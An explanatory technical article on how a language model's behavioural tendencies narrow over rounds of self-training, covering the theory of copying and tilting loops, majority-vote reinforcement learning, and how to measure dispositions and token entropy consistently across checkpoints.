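# Measuring how language-model dispositions sharpen across rounds of self-training

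## What disposition sharpening is and when self-training produces it

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Software produces a response by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Self-training means training a model on text it generated, usually after a filter has selected some of the outputs. One cycle of generating and then training is a round. Developers use self-training because human-written examples and human labels are expensive, and because it often raises scores on tasks such as mathematics. It can also narrow the model's range of behavior, so a model that once responded to a request in several ways may, some rounds later, respond in the same way almost every time.

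Disposition sharpening is the narrowing of a model's behaviours, rather than of its exact wordings. The theory behind it is fairly clean, but most of the experiments come from recent preprints on models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and many track answers to mathematics problems, not traits such as caution or flattery.

### Dispositions as probabilities

A disposition is a tendency to show a labelled behaviour, expressed as a probability over repeated samples on a stated set of prompts. For example, if a prompt comes from someone who wants to quit a steady job, and 60 of 100 sampled responses are labelled "advises caution", the estimate for that prompt is 0.60. The estimate depends on both the model and decoding settings such as temperature, which shrinks or exaggerates the differences between probabilities before each draw. Comparisons between rounds therefore need a measurement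 sampler, a fixed set of decoding settings used for every checkpoint, regardless of the settings that produced the training data. A minority behaviour is any behaviour less frequent than the most common one on a prompt, and a behaviour is near-deterministic once its probability passes a stated threshold such as 0.95.

If p is the probability of a behaviour on one prompt, the product p(1 − p) measures how unsettled the model's behaviour is there. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when p reaches 0 or 1. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats successive models as generations of a breeding population and uses the corresponding measure from genetics, heterozygosity, the probability that two independent draws differ. With two behaviours, heterozygosity equals 2p(1 − p).

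Three different changes can hide behind the remark that a model "has become more cautious". Amplification is a rise in the average of p over the prompts. It need not involve any sharpening: if p climbs from 0.2 to 0.5 on every prompt, the trait has more than doubled and the model has become harder to predict. Narrowing within a prompt is a fall in p(1 − p), in whichever direction p moves. Polarisation between prompts means that p goes up on some prompts and down on others, so that the prompts grow apart. An identity from elementary statistics ties these together. With p̄ for the average over prompts,

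p̄(1 − p̄) = (average of p(1 − p) within prompts) + (variance of p between prompts).

If the average stays the same, any decrease in the within-prompt term must be matched by an equal increase in the between-prompt term. An example in *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the average can reveal. A model answers correctly with probability 0.9 on half of its prompts and 0.2 on the other half, and training on its own majority answers then moves these probabilities to 1 and 0. Average accuracy falls only from 0.55 to 0.50, but the within-prompt term falls from 0.125 to 0 and the between-prompt term doubles from about 0.12 to 0.25. The average therefore shows a small loss of accuracy, even though the model has stopped varying its answers to any given prompt.

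Sharpening is the concentration of probability on outputs or behaviours that the model already favoured. Training that installs a new habit also eventually reduces p(1 − p), but it isn't sharpening, because it concentrates probability on something the model didn't favour before.

### The loops in use

The simplest self-training loop is imitation, which repeatedly samples from the model and fine-tunes on the samples. Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, ran one with distilgpt2, a very small language model, generating text from fixed prompts such as "The" and "In" and fine-tuning the model on the results. The loop was continual, meaning each round started from the previous round's weights. In a re-initialised loop, each round starts from the original weights and only the data carry over. Chen measured text statistics, not behaviours. With random sampling and no outside data,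 some variety of word pairs survived, but the model's fit to real text became much worse.

In rejection sampling, the model produces several responses to each prompt and is fine-tuned only on the highest-scoring ones. Preference training uses pairs of the model's own outputs and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. If the model also does the grading, the training involves no outside judgement. Majority-vote methods need no grader, because they sample many answers to a question and provisionally treat the most common final answer as correct. The model is then either fine-tuned on the responses that reached that answer or rewarded for them through reinforcement learning. The best-known reward-based method is TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning).

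He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide such self-made rewards into those that measure agreement among samples and those that measure the model's certainty about a single sample. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a large set of mathematics problems with five of these rewards, and the choice of reward affected what the model became certain of. Rewarding the raw probability of a response shortened the responses, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rewarding low entropy (low uncertainty about the next token) produced repetitive padding. Training with majority voting degraded more slowly, which He and colleagues attribute to its use of final answers rather than individual tokens.

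You cannot always tell from a method's name which weights each round starts from. Reinforcement learning on majority votes normally runs as a continual loop, because fresh samples come from the current weights. Rejection sampling and preference training can start each round from either the latest or the original model, so a description of the filter alone is not enough to tell which was used. *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) analyses an intermediate arrangement, in which the model returns to its initial weights before each new question but goes through several updates on that question.

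Reinforcement learning adds another choice, the reference model, which is easily confused with the starting weights. Most recipes penalise the trained model for moving away from this reference, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference can be the latest model or the original one. A loop can therefore start each round from the latest weights and still penalise distance from the original model. Penalising that distance completely changes the long-run result, as the update rules below show.

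### Sharpening as stored search

Self-training can improve a model even though the model's own outputs give it no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain is computational. Finding the most probable response to a prompt can be extremely hard, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. A model may therefore be able to recognise a good response that it rarely produces.

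"Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism" defines sharpening as any process that tilts a model toward responses with a higher self-reward, a score that depends only on the model itself. Its theory uses the simplest candidate for this score, the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole response. Sharpening can be done without training by drawing N responses and keeping the most probable one, but this requires generating N responses for every question. Fine-tuning the model on the selected responses moves that computation into training, after which a single ordinary draw tends to give what the search used to find.

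The reinforcement-learning version maximises the self-reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. A smaller β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model and a higher power. With β = 1 the power is 2, so every base probability is squared and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the base model's top response.

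Sampling limits this. In their worst-case lower bound, the number of samples required grows with the average of one over the top response's probability under the base model, so a top response that the base model gives once in ten thousand draws takes many samples to find. Their experiments support the premise that a model's certainty can track the quality of its responses. Across six tasks and seven models, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding (taking the likeliest token at each step), and fine-tuning on the responses picked this way helped in the subset of cases where they tried it. For Phi3.5-Mini on mathematics problems, correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

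The analysis concerns whole responses and one update from a fixed base. Extending it to behaviours and to many rounds is an idealisation that can fail. Suppose caution has probability 0.6, spread evenly over 60 wordings, and encouragement has probability 0.4, spread evenly over four stock replies. Each cautious wording then has probability 0.01 and each stock reply 0.1. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises encouragement to 0.87. The most likely individual responses gain probability, as the theory requires, but caution, which was the more likely behaviour, loses it. Majority voting avoids this reversal because every response in the same answer class earns the same reward, so the tilt applies to the class as a whole.

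### Copying, and two ways of tilting

Consider one prompt with two behaviours, the favoured one at p = 0.60.

Under pure copying, a new model learns the exact frequencies in n samples from its predecessor. The samples may contain 57 or 64 cautious replies in place of 60, but the errors have no preferred direction. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the point for the simplest word-frequency models: the expected share of a minority form stays the same from round to round, with variance p(1 − p)/n when the new samples replace all the old text. The spread nonetheless shrinks. Call the next round's value p′. Its expected square is p² + p(1 − p)/n, hence

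E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

The same factor applies every round, and Gilestro gives the general form for any number of behaviours. With 100 samples a round, the expected spread halves in about 69 rounds. Rare behaviours can disappear sooner. A behaviour with probability 0.02 has a 13% chance of being absent from a batch of 100, and a model that only copies its samples can never recover it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) illustrates the random drift with 25 simulated chains of yes-or-no samples, 100 to a generation.

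Repeated copying eventually makes a model always choose the same behaviour, but not necessarily the one it favoured at first. The expected probability of the favoured behaviour stays at 0.60, and the probability stops changing only at 0 or 1, so the favoured behaviour takes over in 60% of chains and the minority behaviour in 40%. Across many prompts that drifted independently, the average probability would hardly change, while the probabilities for individual prompts would move towards 0 or 1.

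Real learners do not copy their training data exactly. When Gilestro put small neural networks through the same loop, the two sequence generators spread probability onto items they had never seen and collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts. An image autoencoder concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. These biases, which Bayesian accounts of iterated learning represent as a prior, can outweigh the sampling noise. Outside data also changes the result. In Gilestro's exact model, ten real samples a round preserve about 95% of the real data's diversity, regardless of how many synthetic samples are added. Chen also shows that a fixed share of outside data keeps entropy above a floor. For loops without outside data, Chen only bounds long-run entropy near the logarithm of the sample size, which does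 not constrain a disposition with two outcomes.

A filter changes the picture, since it pushes in a consistent direction. Take squaring as the filter and apply it to the current model every round:

p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The probability rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.835, 0.96 and 0.998 over four rounds. The odds, p/(1 − p), square each round, so their logarithm doubles, from 0.41 to 0.81, 1.62, 3.24 and 6.49. Drift with 100 samples would need hundreds of rounds to approach the same result. The sampler alone can cause this, without a filter. If the two behaviours differ in a single token, drawing the training data at temperature 0.5 squares the odds exactly. At 0.7, the setting in Chen's sampling run, the log-odds grow by a factor of 1.43 a round. A loop that its designers describe as imitation may therefore be a tilting loop.

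He et al. show that with a majority-vote reward, one exact update from the current model multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whatever those odds are. The log-odds therefore rise by a constant amount each round instead of doubling, and the total probability of the other answers eventually shrinks by the factor e^(−1/β) each round. Practical training takes one gradient step where the formula assumes full optimisation, so the log-odds rise by less. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability keeps rising, which they checked empirically.

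When the reference is fixed at the original model, Kaya and colleagues' exact update multiplies each original probability by the exponential of its current reward over β, then rescales the results. The previous round's probabilities enter only through the reward. If the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, and β is constant, the reward is the same in every round, so the probabilities change only in the first update. The table follows each rule from a starting probability of 0.60, with β = 1 for the tilts.

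| Round | Copying (expected value) | Squaring the current model | Vote reward, current model as reference | Vote reward, original model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.835 | 0.917 | 0.803 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.803 |

In the right-hand column, the initial majority answer keeps its place even when it is wrong, and a correct minority answer falls from 0.40 to about 0.20 and stays there. A fixed reference alone does not prevent compounding, because the stop also depends on leaving the reward unnormalised. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this kind of training, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. Kaya and colleagues note that this acts like a changing β. As the model grows more certain,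 the standard deviation shrinks and the reward has a stronger effect. Putting the exact standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward into their formula, again with β = 1, gives the majority answer a probability of 0.92 after one round, 0.98 after two and more than 0.999 after three.

### Majority voting as a flow

Gradient training moves in small steps, and Yang and colleagues model it as a continuous flow. They take one prompt, lump all wrong answers into a single alternative, and let p be the probability of the correct answer. Each step draws an odd number K of responses, rewards those that match the majority, and normalises the rewards within the group. The derivation leaves out the KL penalty and the clipping that limits step sizes in practice. For K = 3 their general expression reduces to

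rate of change of p = √2 · η · p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1),

where η is the learning rate. The sign comes from the last factor alone. Above one half p rises toward 1, below one half it falls toward 0, and at exactly one half it stands still, but in the way that a pencil stands on its point: any nudge sends it off. This is an unstable equilibrium, and it explains the model that split its prompts between 0.9 and 0.2. It also makes lock-in hard to predict for prompts near the middle, where a few unlucky samples can decide the direction.

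When all three responses agree, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Because of the squared factors, p rises fastest near 0.72, and its rise slows sharply close to 1, where 1 − p shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. Under exact updates, 1 − p shrinks geometrically, which is much faster, so a forecast of when a behaviour's probability will pass 0.999 depends heavily on which description fits.

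The threshold of one half applies when there are only two possible answers. With more answers, the most probable one may have well under half of the probability, and Kaya and colleagues define the majority as the most probable class. They also bound the effect of chance in sampling, finding that with 32 samples a round, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.75 or more has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most probable through ten exact updates.

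The analysis so far treats each prompt in isolation, but prompts share the model's weights. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on six mathematics problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, then tested two problems outside the training set. The model's answers to both went from wrong to right. Training on one prompt can evidently change the answer to another, so the flow is a good guide to the pressure on an isolated prompt but a poor guide to how results on a whole test set will change.

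### Why greedy benchmarks miss it

Many benchmarks score a single response produced by greedy decoding. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the most probable response whenever that response has more than half of the probability. In the earlier example, one behaviour's probability rose from 0.60 to 0.998. If each behaviour is a single fixed response, greedy decoding returns the majority response in every round, starting with round zero, so the score cannot change. Yet the minority behaviour's chance of appearing at least once in ten samples falls from 99% to about 1.5%.

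Accuracy averaged over many samples does reflect the change, but the result is ambiguous. Sampled accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.998 if the favoured answer is correct, which looks like learning, and falls from 0.40 to 0.002 if it is wrong.

Per-problem runs by He and colleagues come close to the idealised case. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each, rewarding the model's own certainty. The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of the 25. On the other 22, the model became more certain but its greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, so a benchmark that scores greedy answers would have shown no change.

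## Setting up comparable measurements across rounds

Greedy benchmarks can miss sharpening, so estimates of a disposition have to come from repeated samples. Those estimates depend on the model, the decoding settings, the prompts, the random seeds, the amount of text and the judge that labels the responses. If anything other than the model changes between rounds, it can shift the estimate when the weights are the same or hide the effect of a real change in them. Comparing rounds therefore requires keeping everything except the checkpoint fixed.

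### Checkpoints and anchor prompts

Researchers should save the model's weights after every round, starting with round 0, the model before any self-training. Round 0 is the baseline for later rounds, and a better measurement devised partway through can be applied to earlier rounds only if their checkpoints still exist. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on its own text for nine rounds in a continual loop, and could later re-sample 55 final checkpoints under settings that the original measurement had not used. Researchers should also save the generated text. Srivastava had not kept it for two other experiments, so the released word counts leave those experiments out.

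Anchor prompts are a fixed set of prompts that you use to measure every checkpoint and never train on. Suppose a model advises caution with probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the rest, for an average of 0.55. If 60% of the prompts in a new sample are of the first kind, the average rises to 0.62 even though the model hasn't changed.

### One measurement sampler

Two decoding settings do most of the damage. Temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, discards the others and rescales. If a single token decides between two behaviours, the measured probability of the favoured one follows directly:

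| Checkpoint's own probability | Measured at temperature 0.5 | Measured at temperature 2 | Measured at top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

If the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5 between measurements, the favoured token's probability in an unchanged checkpoint seems to rise from 0.60 to 0.69, as much as a full round of squaring would add. A real rise from 0.60 to 0.69 would not show up if the temperature went from 1 to 2. Top-p can mislead even when its threshold stays fixed. At a threshold of 0.95, a real rise from 0.94 to 0.96 looks like a jump to 1.00, because the favoured token now meets the threshold alone. At a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.99 are both measured as 1.00, which hides any sharpening between them.

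Temperature 1 with no truncation is the natural choice for measuring probabilities near certainty because it samples from the model's own distribution. These settings occasionally produce a very improbable token, which can derail a long response. A separate measurement at the deployment settings shows what users would see.

Srivastava measured every model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, then again at top-p 0.9 and 1. For models trained on text sampled at temperature 1, word-frequency entropy rose by 0.22 bits over nine rounds when measured at top-p 0.9 but fell by 0.13 bits at top-p 1, even though the weights were the same. Srivastava also measured round 0 at each new setting, which was necessary to calculate these changes.

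Default settings can also change the results. Srivastava's code set temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) and took everything else from the checkpoint's configuration file. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, that file included a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens already in the context less likely. When this model trained on text sampled at top-p 0.80, its collision entropy, which rises as two randomly drawn words become less likely to match, went up by 0.47 bits over nine rounds. It went down in the nine other conditions Srivastava compared. In a matched rerun without the penalty, it fell by 1.18 bits. The penalty had been the same in every round, so holding a setting fixed does not prevent it from affecting the trend. The rerun removed the penalty from both training and measurement, so it does not show which use of the penalty caused the reversal.

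Stop tokens are another inherited default. The German and Hindi checkpoints in the same study had an ordinary word fragment set as their end-of-text marker, so a continuation ended whenever the model produced that fragment. This affected about 21 of roughly 100,000 continuations, which is few enough to ignore, but finding that out required a check. It is safer to print and save the complete configuration that the software actually used.

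### Seeds, and a collapse that came from the sampler

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced a rapid loss of word variety to the way vLLM, a program for running language models, assigns random numbers. To choose a token, vLLM draws one random number for every entry in the vocabulary and emits the entry with the largest ratio of probability to random number. For any single request to a fixed model, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. But if a user sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same random numbers at the same position, so the words that draw small numbers turn up in unrelated texts. If the next round reuses the seed, the same words are favored again, by a wider margin because fine-tuning has raised their probability.

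Liu and Han ran re-initialised loops on eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round the model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a filter kept 2,100 of the results for training. The main statistic was the number of distinct four-word sequences divided by the total number, over 800 texts. It started at 0.98 or above in the two models that went through all four seed rules, and ended round 3 as follows:

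| Seed rule | Shared by the batch | Returns every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, reused | yes | yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One seed, new each round | yes | no | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| A seed per request, reused | no | yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A seed per request, new each round | no | no | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The fast loss occurred only when the seed was both shared and reused. Under those conditions, seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38, while the same seven stayed at 0.98 or above when every request had a new seed. The two models tested at temperature 0.7 did not show the effect. Most conditions were run with only one chain.

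Liu and Han then separated the effect of the weights from that of the sampler by decoding the same round-3 StableLM-2-1.6B weights with a shared seed and with a separate seed per request. With the shared seed, the model scored 0.153 and one phrase appeared in every text. With separate seeds, it scored 0.822 and the phrase still appeared in 46% of texts. Most of the measured collapse therefore came from the sampler during measurement, although some came from changes in the weights over the three rounds.

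The fault would be worse in a behavioural test than in these phrase counts, because evaluators send one prompt many times. If a model responds cautiously with probability 0.60, a hundred identical requests under one seed return a hundred near-copies of one response, so the estimate comes out close to 0 or 1 and the model wrongly appears near-deterministic. Liu and Han found this calling pattern in a published pipeline that sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time. In one iteration of its released Gemma-2-27B data, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times. They do not claim to know how much of that work's results depends on the duplication.

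Each request therefore needs its own seed, which software can compute from the run, the round and the request number. Measurement seeds should also differ from the seeds used to generate the training data, because sampling a model with the same random draws that produced its training text gives a biased estimate of its probabilities. Otherwise, the same measurement seeds can be reused on successive checkpoints, which can make the comparison less noisy.

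### Samples and length of text

Each round should use the same number of samples per prompt, because many statistics grow with that number. A behaviour with probability 0.05 appears at least once in 40% of batches of ten samples and in 99% of batches of a hundred.

Counts of distinct words depend just as strongly on the length of the text. In Srivastava's GPT-2 runs with training temperature 1, round 9 had 43% fewer distinct words than round 0 over the full length shared by each pair of texts, which was tens of thousands of words. Over the first 13,000 words, it had 24% fewer. Over the first 1,000 words or fewer, round 9 had more distinct words than round 0 in all five training seeds. This is probably because "the" had dropped from 4.9% of words to 1.8%, which leaves room for more variety in a short sample, while the loss of rare words shows only in a long one.

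Output length can also change across rounds. StableLM-2-1.6B, sampled with a separate seed for each request, went from 91 words per continuation to 100 in three rounds. Comparisons should therefore use the same number of words from each round, set low enough for the shortest round to reach. Some of Srivastava's high-temperature runs shrank to under 11,100 words and could not meet the 13,000-word budget. Measurements of behaviour should use a fixed maximum response length and record how many responses reach it, since truncation can remove a caveat in the last paragraph. All measurements should come before any training filter, which may remove the repetitive texts that would reveal a problem.

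### The judge and the log

A label such as "advises caution" often comes from another language model acting as judge. The judge's version, instructions and decoding settings should stay the same in every round. The model under test should not judge itself, because training would also change its standards. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, 2026) ran a continual loop for three rounds on OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and had GPT-4o compare the synthetic text with the original training corpus. When the 7B model generated without a prompt, GPT-4o preferred the synthetic text in 10.8% of pairs in round 1, 6.2% in round 2 and 1.4% in round 3. These rates are comparable only if the judge and the reference text stay the same throughout. If a provider retires the judge, its replacement has to relabel the saved responses from every round,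 including round 0. Resubmitting a few dozen human-labelled responses each round can show whether a hosted judge has changed without notice.

Automatic scores need the same care. Nakamura and colleagues report a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) of 9.607 for the 13B base model in their main results and 10.500 in their control experiment. Whatever its cause, this gap is larger than the rise from 9.607 to 10.242 over three rounds of unprompted self-training. Comparing the control experiment's baseline with round 3 of the main results would therefore falsely show an improvement.

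A good log lets you rerun an old checkpoint, but it doesn't guarantee the same text. When Liu and Han reran identical prompts with identical seeds, only 13% of StableLM-2-1.6B's texts were identical, because tiny arithmetic differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Rerunning a whole loop moved the four-word score by up to 0.017 on the same computing cluster and up to 0.07 between clusters. It therefore helps to record the hardware and library versions, and to remeasure a saved checkpoint when either changes. Srivastava could not exactly reproduce one quality score because the log lacked the scoring model's revision and the script's arguments.

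### Controls

Resampling one unchanged checkpoint with new seeds shows how much the measurements vary without any training. In six such series, Srivastava found that min-entropy, which depends only on the most common word, changed by up to 0.24 bits at 13,000 words. At about 70,000 words, no entropy measure changed by more than 0.061 bits, so the control has to use the same number of words as the real measurement. A candidate alarm for two diversity measures moving in opposite directions fired on all six untrained series until Srivastava required each change to exceed 0.20 bits.

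Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model, so another control is to train on human text with the same settings and amount of data. When Srivastava did this with GPT-2, perplexity on unseen human text improved to 0.60 of its starting value, but the model used fewer distinct words and used its most common word less often. The same changes had appeared after self-training at temperature 1, so they are not by themselves evidence that self-generated data damages a model. Nakamura and colleagues trained the 7B model on a billion tokens from a real corpus, and its average benchmark score rose from 59.9 to 60.6. After a billion tokens of its own text, the score fell to 59.7 instead. The 13B model stayed at 65.3 with the real corpus and fell to 64.5 with its own text. These differences are small and cover one round, but they are evidence against the training settings as the cause of the declines.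 Human text reflects dispositions of its own, so for behavioural work the closest match is human responses to the same kinds of prompts.

Running the loop in both re-initialised and continual form tests whether change accumulates in the weights. Liu and Han ran both for StableLM-2-1.6B, with a separate seed for each request. After three rounds the four-word scores were 0.999 and 0.998 and perplexity was 132 in both, so they found no sign of accumulation. However, they ran only one chain of each kind, and the score was too close to its maximum to show much change. The fast collapse under the reused shared seed happened in re-initialised loops, so data alone can carry a change from round to round.

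Running several chains with different training seeds helps show whether a change is typical or due to chance. In a single chain of Minitron-4B, whose shared seed changed every round, the most frequent phrase appeared in 7% of texts in round 7 and 30% in round 8, but one chain cannot show whether such a jump is typical. Rounds within a chain depend on each other, so the number of independent observations is the number of chains. With only five chains, an exact two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625 even if all five move in the same direction.

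### Drift from round 0 and from the previous round

Comparing each round with round 0 can reveal slow change that comparing consecutive rounds misses. At temperature 0.7 with a seed per request, StableLM-2-1.6B's four-word scores from round 0 to round 6 were 0.991, 0.986, 0.983, 0.973, 0.959, 0.945 and 0.916. Reruns at temperature 1 give a rough noise limit of 0.017. The drop from one round to the next doesn't exceed that limit until round 6, but the total drop from round 0 exceeds it by round 3.

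Comparing each round with the previous one shows when the change happens. Under the reused shared seed, the same model lost 0.077, 0.467 and 0.285 in successive rounds, so it lost the most in round 2, while its distance from round 0 kept growing.

When each round is compared with round 0, an overestimate at round 0 makes every later round look lower. If each round is instead compared with the one before it, an overestimate at round 3, for example, inflates the change from round 2 to round 3 and shrinks the next, which can look like a jump followed by a recovery. Measuring round 0 several times and averaging the results reduces the error in the round 0 estimate. Each repeat should use the standard budget, because one larger sample would change any statistic that depends on length.

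### The record for each round

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Weights, starting weights, reference model, training settings and seed |
| Training data | Prompts, generated text before and after filtering, complete sampler settings |
| Anchor prompts | The exact file, with any chat formatting |
| Measurement sampler | Every setting in force, including defaults, stop tokens and the seed of each request |
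| Budget | Samples per prompt, words counted, maximum length, share of responses that reached it |
| Judge | Version, instructions, settings, agreement with the human-labelled set |
| Responses | Raw text with prompt number and label |
| Environment | Hardware and library versions |
| Results | Estimate for each prompt, change from round 0 and from the previous round, spread in the resampling control |

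## Measuring token entropy

Token entropy is the uncertainty of a model's next-token distribution, averaged over positions. It needs no judge or labels, so it is one of the easiest measurements to take at every checkpoint. A drop in token entropy means that the model's wording has become more predictable, but not necessarily that its behaviour has narrowed. Experiments have given conflicting results about which kinds of training lower it.

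### From logits to an average

At each position the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives the probabilities. The Shannon entropy of these probabilities is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The entropy is then 0.83 nats (using natural logarithms) or 1.20 bits (using base 2). Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, use nats, sum over the full vocabulary and average over the generated positions. Other papers use bits, so check the unit before comparing figures.

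You can measure entropy on the same fixed passages for every checkpoint, or on responses that each checkpoint writes itself. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) uses the second option to define policy entropy, the usual term in reinforcement learning. This option links token entropy directly to the variety of whole responses. If you sample at temperature 1 without truncation, the expected sum of the token entropies along a response equals the entropy of the distribution over complete responses.

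Entropy on the model's own samples and entropy on fixed contexts can change differently because training changes which contexts the model reaches. Suppose the first token of a response selects either a formulaic reply, whose later tokens average 0.2 bits of entropy, or a free-form reply, whose later tokens average 1 bit. Both kinds of reply are about 100 tokens long. If training raises the probability of the formulaic reply from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, entropy on the model's own samples falls from about 0.60 to 0.28 bits per token. Entropy on fixed contexts taken equally from the middle of both kinds of reply stays at 0.60 bits per token.

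When entropy is measured on fixed contexts, the size of the decline depends on the choice of passages. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and measured entropy on both prompts and responses. Both fell, but entropy on prompts fell faster in the training domain than outside it. Entropy on fixed text can also fall while prediction gets worse. When Srivastava trained GPT-2 on text sampled with top-p truncation, the model became more confident on human text but gave that text a lower probability.

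### Four orders of entropy

Shannon entropy belongs to a family called the Rényi entropies. For order α, the formula in bits is

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) · log₂ Σ p(v)^α.

Higher orders of Rényi entropy give more weight to common outcomes. Order 0 is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, however rare. Order 1, taken as a limit, is Shannon entropy. Order 2 is collision entropy, which depends on the probability that two independent draws match. Order infinity is min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome.

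A distribution with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 has four outcomes, so its order-0 entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its Shannon entropy is 1.75 bits. The squared probabilities add up to 0.344, which gives a collision entropy of 1.54 bits, and the top probability of 0.5 gives a min-entropy of 1 bit. The next table compares this distribution with one that has lost an outcome and spread its probability evenly over the remaining three.

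| Distribution | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Orders 0 and 1 fall while orders 2 and infinity rise. Whether diversity has gone up or down therefore depends on the order.

### Word frequencies after nine rounds

Srivastava found the same disagreement in self-trained models. The experiment computed Rényi entropies from word frequencies, treating each word's share of the generated text as its probability, so it needed no logits. The GPT-2 loops ran for nine rounds and covered 20 combinations of training temperature and top-p, with five seeds each. The measurement sampler again used temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. The table gives average changes in bits from round 0 to round 9 for five of the training temperatures without truncation. The last column is the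 model's perplexity on a held-out novel, Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, divided by its round-0 value.

| Training temperature | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −4.35 | −3.39 | −1.50 | −0.59 | 11.6 |
| 0.90 | −2.91 | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 | 7.8 |
| 1.00 | −0.81 | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 | 3.8 |
| 1.10 | +0.88 | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 | 8.1 |
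| 1.25 | +1.44 | +4.36 | +6.62 | +6.66 | 45.0 |

As training temperature rises, each order of entropy switches from a loss to a gain at a different temperature. Srivastava interpolated these crossings from a finer grid: 0.927 for min-entropy, 0.962 for collision entropy, 0.997 for Shannon entropy and 1.035 for order 0. Their ranking stayed the same in all 4,000 resamplings of the five seeds. The third decimal is less reliable, because refining the grid moved the collision-entropy crossing from 0.949 to 0.962.

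In an idealised loop with unlimited samples and perfect learning, entropies of every order above zero would cross at a temperature of exactly 1, because lower temperatures sharpen a distribution and higher ones flatten it. No theory yet fully explains why the real model's entropies cross at different temperatures. Because of these separate crossings, one entropy measure can rise while another falls at training temperatures between 0.927 and 1.035.

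Temperature 1 lies inside this interval. Over the first 13,000 words, the number of distinct words fell by 24%, as noted earlier, but collision entropy rose by 0.91 bits because the most common words had become less dominant. The ten most common words at round 0, all function words such as "the", account for the whole fall in the probability that two random words match. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words, entropy fell on average at all four orders.

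A rise in entropy can also look like a recovery when the model is getting worse. At a training top-p of 0.60, raising the training temperature from 1.00 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but it also increased perplexity from 11.6 to 37.3 times its starting value.

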